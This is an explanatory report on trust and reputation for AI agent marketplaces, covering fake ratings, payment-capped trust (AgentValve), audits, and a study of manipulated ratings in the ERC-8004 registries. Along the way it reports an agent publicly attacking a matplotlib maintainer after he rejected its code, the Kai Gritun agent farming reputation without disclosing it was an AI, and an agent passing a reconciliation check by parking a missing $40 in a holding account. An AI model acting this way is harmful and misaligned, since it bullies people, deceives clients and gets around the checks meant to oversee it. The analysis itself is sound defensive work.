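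Lowering an agent's score with false complaints often takes fewer ratings than raising it with fake praise. If an agent has 20 ratings with an average of 95 out of 100, a rival can push the average below 90 with two ratings of zero. An agent with 20 ratings and an average of 90 would need 20 more ratings of 100 to reach 95. Most scores on real platforms are near the top of the scale, so most agents could lose more from a rival's complaints than they could gain from the same number of compliments.

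A platform can make both self-praise and sabotage more expensive by accepting ratings only from clients who paid. Suppose a job costs $150 and the platform keeps 10 percent. An operator that hires itself through a friend's account loses only the $15 fee on each job, so 20 fake ratings cost it $300. A rival would spend the same $300 to leave just two ratings of zero, and most of that money would go to the victim. Requiring payment therefore deters sabotage more than self-praise, as long as the rival can't get a refund by complaining.

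This defence excludes honest feedback on free trial jobs, which newcomers rely on. It can also reveal who hired whom. The platform could keep the payment private and show only that it took place, but clients would then have to trust the platform's word.

An attacker can also damage someone's reputation outside the rating system. In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used graphing library, and a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh said the agent was trying to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. The agent appears to have run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for operating AI agents, and Willison thinks it was autonomous enough to have responded by itself. Readers should check the original request and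 the maintainer's reasons before believing such a post.

### Trust limited by honest links

If an operator controls 1,000 identities, they can all praise one another. EigenTrust limits the benefit by returning a fixed share of all trust to the pre-trusted parties in each round. Suppose the fake identities keep all their trust within the group, and honest firms give the group 1 percent of the network's total trust in each round. If EigenTrust returns 20 percent, the group's share levels off at 4 percent, since 0.8 × (4 + 1) = 4. This limit doesn't depend on the number of fake identities.

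*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that limits how much money a client risks, since she can't work out a safe amount from a share of trust. Each link in the network records how much money one agent trusts another with. A client can pay a provider she has never dealt with if a chain of links connects them and every link has enough spare capacity. She can also split a payment over several chains.

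In their small example, A and C are honest, and B is an attacker who has created four extra identities. Two links, each with a capacity of 10 (say, in dollars), lead from the honest agents into B's group. B can set the links inside his group to $1,000 or $1 million, but every payment from an honest agent must enter the group through one of those two links. Honest agents can therefore have at most $20 at risk with B's group at any moment.

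A payment goes through three stages.

1. The client's software looks for chains of links that can carry the payment.

2. A program on a blockchain checks those chains, transfers the money and reserves the same amount of capacity on every link used. If A has $10 at stake with B's group, only $10 is left for all other honest clients.

3. The client reports on the job. A good report frees the capacity and also creates a direct link from her to the provider, or strengthens an existing one, by the amount she paid. A neutral report only frees the capacity. A bad report destroys it, so if A and C both report fraud on $10 payments, no honest client can pay B's group until it gains new links.

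New providers have no incoming links, so they must buy one with a nonrefundable fee. One of the network's founding trusted agents extends the newcomer a link equal to the fee. A thief who pays $150 for a link and then steals $150 gains nothing. An honest newcomer pays once, and each satisfied client then adds to her capacity. She can pay a smaller fee if she accepts smaller jobs, but a poor newcomer still starts more slowly than a rich one.

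Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links derived from Ethereum transactions. They added up to 10,000 fake identities to groups they treated as hostile. AgentValve's limit stayed the same throughout. Two simpler rules, based on the number of good ratings and the reported value of past deals, allowed 10,000 times as much money to be at risk. This difference is almost entirely due to the design, because the simpler rules gave each identity its own allowance. The test is therefore better evidence that the software works as intended than that real attackers would fail.

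The limit also blocks many honest payments. The researchers tried 100 payments of at most about $12 each, between agents connected by a chain of links.

| Limits on routes | Approved | Refused because of these limits | Refused because the links were too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of up to 2 links | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Up to 4 chains of up to 6 links | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| Up to 8 chains of up to 10 links | 50% | 6% | 44% |

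Even under the most generous limits, half the payments failed. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, all payments succeeded under the same limits. AgentValve might therefore work well in a mature market, but clients most need protection from strangers in a young market, which has few links and many newcomers.

Longer chains allow more payments but make sabotage easier. An attacker can pay honest agents for real jobs to gain links to them, then send payments through those links and file false complaints. Each complaint destroys capacity between honest agents along the chain. Zhang and colleagues proved that with chains of up to 10 links, each dollar paid to honest agents can destroy at most $9 of this capacity. On the Ethereum network, each dollar destroyed about $3.60 on average with chains of up to eight links.

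The limit caps the money at risk at any one time, so losses can still add up. A client who files good reports on 20 jobs at $150 each has extended her bookkeeper $3,000 of trust, and he could then steal that much in one payment. If she doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline for reports, the system assumes a neutral result and frees the capacity, which can then be used to defraud someone else. The error in account 137 took more than three months to surface, so catching it would have required a long deadline, which would tie up honest participants' capacity. Like escrow, the limit also covers only the payment, not the penalties an error can cause.

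AgentValve also reduces its users' privacy. The trust network is public, so anyone can work out which accounts have paid and trusted each other. If a rival learns which account belongs to the bookkeeper, she can see how much business he does and with which other accounts.

### Good results that mislead

An operator can improve its record without any false ratings by choosing easy jobs. Agent A in the earlier comparison would score 79 percent on an even mix of easy and hard accounts, but its operator could raise that to 98 percent by declining every hard one. The platform could assign some jobs at random and count a refusal without a good reason as a failure. But a newcomer may sensibly refuse work beyond its ability, and punishing it for that would encourage it to take jobs it will do badly. It is safer to show each agent's refusals separately from its score.

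An agent can also pass a check without doing what the client wanted. For example, it might post a missing $40 to a holding account so that the books match the bank statement. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish a badly specified goal from an agent's exploitation of one. If the client asked only for the books to match, she is partly at fault. A later reader can judge how much the agent is to blame only if the record includes both the instructions and the test.

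Chishti and colleagues warn that agents and verifiers can also agree to approve bad work, which is another reason to assign verifiers at random. Suppose 5 of a platform's 50 accountants are friends of the operator. If the operator chooses the accountant, it can pick a friend every time. If the platform chooses at random, the chance of getting a friend is 10 percent, and the chance that two different accountants are both friends is less than 1 percent. Using a second accountant doubles the cost of the check and shows the client's books to one more stranger.

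Random audits can deter cheating even if the platform checks only a small share of jobs. Suppose an operator saves $40 on every account by skipping the review, and the platform audits one account in 20. If the auditor can tell whether the review took place, a penalty of just over $800 makes skipping unprofitable, since 800/20 = 40.

If the auditor can see only errors, the penalty has to be much larger. Suppose 20 percent of the agent's drafts are wrong, and an honest review reduces this to 4 percent. Skipping the review raises the chance that an audit finds an error by 16 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed 40/(0.05 × 0.16), or $5,000. An honest operator would pay that penalty on one account in 500, an average of $10 an account. The operator might also need a $5,000 deposit, which a small newcomer may not have. Platforms should therefore keep records of the review itself, such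 as when the bookkeeper opened the draft and what he changed.

Some operators do good work on small jobs so that they can cheat on a large one. They don't need fake ratings, because every earlier result is real. A platform can respond by limiting each new job to at most twice the value of the largest one the operator has completed honestly. Going from $300 to $20,000 would then take seven steps, and an operator that wanted to steal $20,000 would first have to pass up chances to steal almost as much. This makes the fraud slower and more expensive to prepare, but an operator that reaches the largest jobs has no bigger job to lose by cheating. For those jobs, the platform should also require a deposit or hold the payment until someone has checked the work.

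Open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, have already faced something similar. On 1 February 2026, an AI agent opened an account under the name Kai Gritun on GitHub, where programmers share code. Gooding's *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects* reports that the agent submitted 103 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 95 projects within two weeks. Several were merged into major projects, including the software-building tool Nx. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the agent then emailed maintainers to look for paid work and cited the merged changes as proof of its ability.

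The security company Socket, where Gooding works, calls this reputation farming. One of the emails went to Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the database PouchDB. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), Socket fears that agents which can submit huge numbers of changes could prepare the way for supply-chain attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in a component that many other programs use.

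The merged changes may all have been useful, and a human programmer might also use such a record to look for paid work. But at least 87 of the 95 projects received only one request, so hardly any maintainer saw how the agent responded over time. A project that considers giving it more authority should look at how much damage each merged change could have done, since even a hundred corrected spelling mistakes are little reason to let someone edit the code that handles passwords.

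Some maintainers have reacted by shutting strangers out. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, reports a rise in poor AI-written pull requests and says that GitHub has added an option to disable pull requests entirely. That stops reputation farming on a project but, as in Friedman and Resnick's model, it also stops honest newcomers from contributing in the usual way. Other projects ban AI-written contributions. This mainly keeps out people who admit to using AI, because maintainers often can't identify those who hide it. Limiting how many pull requests a new account can have open would exclude fewer people, but an operator could get around the limit by using more accounts.

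### Hidden partners

A joint record is misleading when one partner is hidden. A bookkeeper might tell clients that he closed 200 accounts himself when an agent drafted all of them. If he keeps using the same agent, the record may still predict quite well how he will do on his next job. But the omission matters if a client has forbidden him to send her data to an AI company, or if a firm wants to hire him for work where he can't use the agent. Gooding notes that Kai Gritun didn't disclose on GitHub that it was an AI, although it said so in its email to Lawson.

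Detecting AI use from finished work is unreliable, especially when the work is as standardised as a set of accounts. A platform could instead ask everyone to declare their tools, and clients who need unaided skill could set a supervised test, as professional licensing bodies do. The test costs money and can exclude people who can't travel to it, so clients should require it only for jobs that must be done without an agent.

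The opposite deception is to sell human work as an agent's. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. According to the indictment, he had told them that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines did most of the work by hand. As with hidden reviewers, clients of such a service can expect the same results only while the contractors stay and can keep up with demand.

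A platform can test for hidden human help by sending more work than people could do in the time allowed. Five reviewers who each need 20 minutes per account can repair at most 15 in an hour. If the platform sends 500 practice accounts due within the hour, at least 485 will be the agent's own work. Douceur's puzzles have to arrive at the same time for much the same reason. The test may be expensive for a small operator with an honest agent, so the platform should pay for the computing or use the test only when an operator claims that its agent works alone.

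An operator could also hire an excellent bookkeeper to correct a weak agent's drafts. If the agent gets 40 percent of drafts wrong and the bookkeeper catches 90 percent of those errors, the pair succeeds on 96 percent of accounts. The operator could then dismiss the bookkeeper and advertise the agent with that figure. Saved drafts would expose this, but only if they are the agent's own work. If the operator can delay them, the bookkeeper can correct each draft before the platform saves it. The platform should therefore send the receipts directly to the agent and require the draft within a few minutes. A strong agent can also make a weak bookkeeper look good, and planted errors would expose him.

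Finally, a trusted person can lend his account to an agent. Clients of a licensed accountant, for example, then see his name on work he may never have read. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their real identities, and an accountant who could lose his licence has an especially strong reason to refuse. But an accountant who is close to retirement or badly needs money may accept the risk.

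The platform could look for sudden changes, such as when a bookkeeper who normally reviews five accounts a day approves 60 in one night. It could also require a fingerprint or security key for every approval, though this wouldn't show whether he had read the accounts. A better check is to ask him now and then to explain a change he made. All of these checks involve watching how a named person works, including his hours and speed, and an employer could misuse that information. If the platform only needs to enforce a limit of five accounts a day, it can count his approvals and delete the exact times once the dispute period ends.

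## The ERC-8004 registry and what it recorded

Companies that run marketplaces rarely publish their raw ratings, so outsiders can seldom tell how many are fake. ERC-8004, a draft standard for public registries of AI agents, makes this easier because the registries are on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. An outsider can look up every rating, the address that posted it, and where that address got its first money. Xiong and colleagues examined these records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

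### Three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which its owner can sell or give away. The token links to a registration file, where the owner describes the agent and lists the services it offers. The file has no required field for the agent's model or for a person who reviews its work. Ratings are attached to the token's number, so a buyer of the token gets them too.

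The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. Each entry contains a number and up to two tags that label what the number measures, such as "uptime" or "successRate". The client can add a link to a file with more details, including proof of payment. Clients can withdraw an entry, but it stays visible. Anyone can attach a reply, for instance to show that the client got a refund.

The validation registry records independent checks of agents' work. An agent's owner asks a particular validator to check a job, and the validator posts the result. The validator might rerun the job, after putting down a deposit that it loses if it reports falsely, or it might check a cryptographic proof that the job ran as claimed. The designers expect clients to choose checks according to the stakes, which are low for ordering a pizza and high for a medical diagnosis.

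### From permission to open feedback

The rules for giving feedback changed a lot before the launch. The first column below describes the August 2025 draft of *ERC-8004*, and the second describes a later draft. "Managers" are addresses that the owner has authorised to act for the agent.

| | August 2025 draft | Later draft | Version in use since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can give feedback | A registered client that the agent has authorised | Any address that the agent has authorised | Any address except the agent's owner and managers |
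| Where the rating is | In the client's own file | On the blockchain | On the blockchain |
| Scale | Not fixed | 0 to 100 | Almost any number, including negative ones |
| Whose ratings count in the registry's average | No average provided | Everyone's, unless the reader selects reviewers | Only those of reviewers the reader lists |

It is unclear why the designers stopped requiring the agent's permission, but the later draft contains a possible reason. They concede there that permission only partly prevents spam, because an owner can still create fake clients and authorise them to inflate the agent's reputation.

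An agent could also block honest feedback by withholding permission from a client who seemed likely to complain, or by letting permission expire before anyone found an error. The error in account 137 took more than three months to surface, so a 30-day permission would have expired before the client could report it.

But requiring the agent's permission did prevent false complaints by rivals, who would have needed its signature. In the current version, they need only a new address. The agent no longer decides who can give feedback, so readers have to decide whose feedback to count.

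### The registries in May 2026

Xiong and colleagues found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
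| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53 percent never linked to a registration file, and owners created nearly half of all agents in batches of up to 182. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid but few listed a service. The same one-sentence description of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent" appeared for 49,187 agents, almost all on that chain. The shares of working agents may be even lower than 3, 4 and 15 percent, because these figures count listed services, whether or not they worked.

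A rating counts as having evidence if its linked file names a payment or a task. Reviewers may have dealt with an agent without recording it, so the researchers also searched Base for the type of transfer used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services, usually in the digital dollar USDC. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever sent such a transfer, and they wrote 5.1 percent of the ratings. Some of the others may have used free services or paid another way, but few reviewers can have paid in the way the designers expected.

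Some ratings are hard to explain as customer feedback. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a client could not have learned from the registry what those agents did or how to reach them.

### Numbers without a common scale

Suppose the agent that works with the bookkeeper were in the registry. The platform could post 95 under "successRate", and a café owner could post 5, meaning five stars, under "review". The average would be 50, although both ratings are excellent.

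Real entries have the same problem. On Base, 732 entries under "revenues" average about 1,640, while all 2,946 entries under "trade" are zero. Reading one tag at a time helps only if everyone uses that tag the same way. On Ethereum, the 19 entries under "review" range from 3 to 100 with a median of 4, so some reviewers probably scored out of five and others out of 100.

The registry also has no useful limit on the value of a rating. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, but one more rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

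Scores for the same agent on different blockchains don't agree either. The correlation between the two scores was 0.05 among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 among 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero. Different reviewers using different scales could produce this result even if the agents behaved the same way on each chain.

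*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to link an agent's identities, describes a developer whose agent has three tokens and three separate scores. Xiong and colleagues think that each chain should fix its own ratings first. Otherwise, an operator could buy good ratings on the chain with the weakest defences and use them everywhere.

### Who the flagged reviewers were

A new blockchain address can't pay transaction fees until someone sends it money. Xiong and colleagues identified the address that first funded each reviewer, and grouped reviewers who had the same funder. They also followed chains of payments back to a common source, and merged groups when one address had funded reviewers on different blockchains. They ignored payments from smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), because these programs often serve many unrelated users.

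Reviewers with the same funder don't necessarily have the same owner. A currency exchange or wallet company might send the first money to thousands of unrelated customers. Leaving out smart contracts removes some of these cases, but exchanges also pay customers from ordinary addresses. The researchers call the groups "candidate" campaigns and don't estimate how many flagged reviewers were independent.

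Some platforms in the identity registry act for many users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent tokens on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. A platform that registers agents for its users could also pay their first transaction fees.

The number of ratings per reviewer gives some indication of who the flagged reviewers were. These averages follow from the published totals.

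| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviewers | about 454 | 45 | about 2,784 |
| Ratings per flagged reviewer | 3 | 630 | 41 |
| Ratings per other reviewer | 11 | 35 | 32 |

The case for coordination is weakest on Ethereum. Flagged reviewers there wrote about three ratings each, which could fit either ordinary customers or disposable addresses. They had rated 81 percent of the rated agents that offered a service, but only 9 percent of those with no link to a file. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers targeted the agents clients were most likely to choose. But real customers would also rate agents that offer a service more often than empty registrations.

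On BNB Smart Chain, reviewers averaged 630 ratings each in about 100 days, which looks automated, whoever owned the addresses. In the study's appendices, the researchers describe one funder linked to 20 reviewers, who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on the chain. Nearly three in four of these ratings gave a score of exactly 70. Automated ratings can be honest, for example if a program checks every hour whether an agent responds. But this group's most common tag was "personality", and a program would have little reason to check that every hour.

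The most convincing example is on Base, where one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 addresses that each gave ten agents a score of 100. Seventy-nine of those addresses never made another transaction. Because a contract supplied the money, the shared-funder rule apparently doesn't cover these addresses, so it can miss coordinated reviewers as well as flag independent ones.

On Base, 713 of the 770 ratings that cite a payment (92.6 percent) came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. The researchers conclude that citing a payment doesn't make a rating more likely to be genuine, since reviewers can write anything in the file.

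But 669 ratings on Base cite a payment code that matches a real transfer. At least 612 of these must have come from flagged reviewers, because only 101 of the 770 ratings lack such a code. Some owners may have paid themselves, and some reviewers may have copied codes from other people's payments. Other reviewers may have been real customers whose platform funded their addresses. All but one of the 669 payments went through the same marketplace's escrow system, which would fit the last explanation.

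Removing the flagged ratings also changed the scores of agents that still had other ratings. The typical score fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Flagged reviewers on BNB Smart Chain therefore tended to lower agents' scores, which is odd if they were trying to promote their own agents. They may have wanted to make a new market look busy, but this is a guess.

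### What a rating costs and what it can gain

A reviewer pays only the transaction fee, about a quarter of a cent on Base. A reviewer can lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100 for that fee, because one top rating is enough.

Xiong and colleagues estimated what was at stake by adding up the payments that each agent on Base had received. Among agents with at least one attributable payment, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a rating. These totals leave out escrow payments and payments to addresses shared by several agents, so some agents earned more.

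The comparison shows that manipulation was cheap, but not that it was profitable. The $0.70 is an agent's total income, and an attacker can't expect to gain all of it by changing a score. The study also didn't test whether manipulated scores led clients to choose worse agents or lose money. Operators have little reason to fake ratings while they earn so little, but if payments grew, the current cost of manipulation would do little to deter them.

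### Developments since May

The number of registrations has continued to grow. Zhang and colleagues put it at more than 550,000 across blockchain-based AI markets by October 2026, though they may have counted more chains. But registrations are a poor measure of use. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that found many registrations but little working activity, with most of the useful evidence concentrated in a small group of agents.

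OB-David reports a more favourable result in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a study of Ethereum data up to 9 June. After statistical adjustment, agents that were more active on the blockchain tended to have better reputations. The scores may therefore contain some information, but owners who promote their agents heavily could produce the same pattern by generating both activity and ratings.

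The validation registry, which should provide stronger evidence than client ratings, doesn't seem to have launched on any of the main networks by mid-2026. QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) reported on 26 April that the registry ran only on test networks while a working group finished part of the design. In June, 0G Labs (2026) announced only the identity and reputation registries for its own blockchain. The *ERC-8004* page in the documentation for Monad, another blockchain, lists the validation registry as "coming soon".

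The feedback rules have not become stricter either. *SoK* (2026), a survey from October, still lists ERC-8004 as a draft and describes evidence of completed work as optional.

### The designers' reply

The designers never presented the raw average as a trustworthy score. The later draft of *ERC-8004* describes its contribution as making feedback public in a common format. The designers expected other companies to use that feedback to build reputation systems, including systems that rate the reviewers. Gatta and colleagues likewise note that different marketplaces can combine the same feedback in different ways.

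There is a good case for this division of work. A client who wants reliable bookkeeping and one who wants fast answers need different scores, and a fixed formula would give attackers a single target. Open data also lets outsiders look for abuse, as Xiong and colleagues did, whereas few people outside eBay could do so with eBay's ratings.

But filtering can't add evidence that nobody recorded. A client who counts only ratings that cite a payment or task and come from unflagged reviewers would be left with 57 of the roughly 155,000 ratings on the three chains, all 57 on Base. Her filter may be too strict, since some flagged reviewers could be real customers, but she has no easy way to tell which.

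She also needs to know whose ratings to trust before she can ask the registry for an average. Systems for rating the reviewers were supposed to help, but Xiong and colleagues found that these systems did not yet exist. If she chose a few trusted reviewers herself, she would face the same problem as someone choosing the pre-trusted parties in EigenTrust.

Several companies offer scores for agents. Helixa ignores the raw average rating and calculates its own score out of 100 for agents on Base. By contrast, HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal): ERC-8004 Feedback Summary (Informative)* describes a system that collects each agent's average rating and number of ratings. A score calculated from a manipulated average still reflects the fake ratings.

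Monad's *ERC-8004* page has sample code for a score in which the latest ten ratings count for 70 percent. At Base's prices, an attacker could buy ten ratings for under three cents.

Developers in the public discussion of *ERC-8004* have proposed stronger additions. AgentBond would base scores on completed payments, disputes and deposits that agents lose if they fail, but its developer had launched it only on a test network. CardZero, which makes a payment wallet for agents, runs its own version of the registries on Base. Each of its ratings includes a hash of the published scoring rules, so a reader can limit comparisons to ratings that followed the same rules. This would solve the problem of mixed scales but would not prevent fake reviews, since a fake reviewer could also follow the rules.

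### Recommended changes

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal and recommend six changes.

1. Define a standard test for whether an identity belongs to a working agent, and hide identities that fail it from searches.

2. Give each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, so that readers know whether a higher number is better. Create one standard tag for overall ratings.

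3. Replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. On Base, one address rated the same agent 1,181 times.

4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that software can verify. If that is too difficult at first, show the number of ratings with and without evidence.

5. Make influence more expensive, for instance with a deposit that reviewers lose if a dispute goes against them, or by giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more.

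6. Provide a standard filter that groups reviewers by shared funding or verified identity and limits each group's influence. Extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every address in the owner's funding group.

The researchers haven't built or tested these changes. The first two would place very little burden on honest users and could be introduced immediately. The third would stop one address from rating an agent hundreds of times but, like any robust average, would still be vulnerable to many fake identities.

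Payments will be hard to check. The researchers suggest confirming that the money went to the agent's registered address before the client posted the rating. But 668 of the 669 matching payments on Base went into escrow. The marketplace later pays the agent at a different address, and none of these addresses matched one in the registry. A strict check would therefore reject almost all the existing payment evidence unless the marketplace first linked its jobs to the agents' registered identities.

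Deposits have to be small enough that honest clients still leave feedback. At present, even a $1 deposit would exceed the total recorded income of the typical paid agent on Base. A deposit that rises with the value of the job would make more sense.

A filter based on funding could also exclude the people it should protect. If an exchange had funded 500 genuine clients, a limit on each group's influence might give all 500 no more weight than a single reviewer. The registry could exempt exchanges and other companies that fund many customers, but someone would have to maintain a list of them, and attackers could fund their addresses through a listed company.
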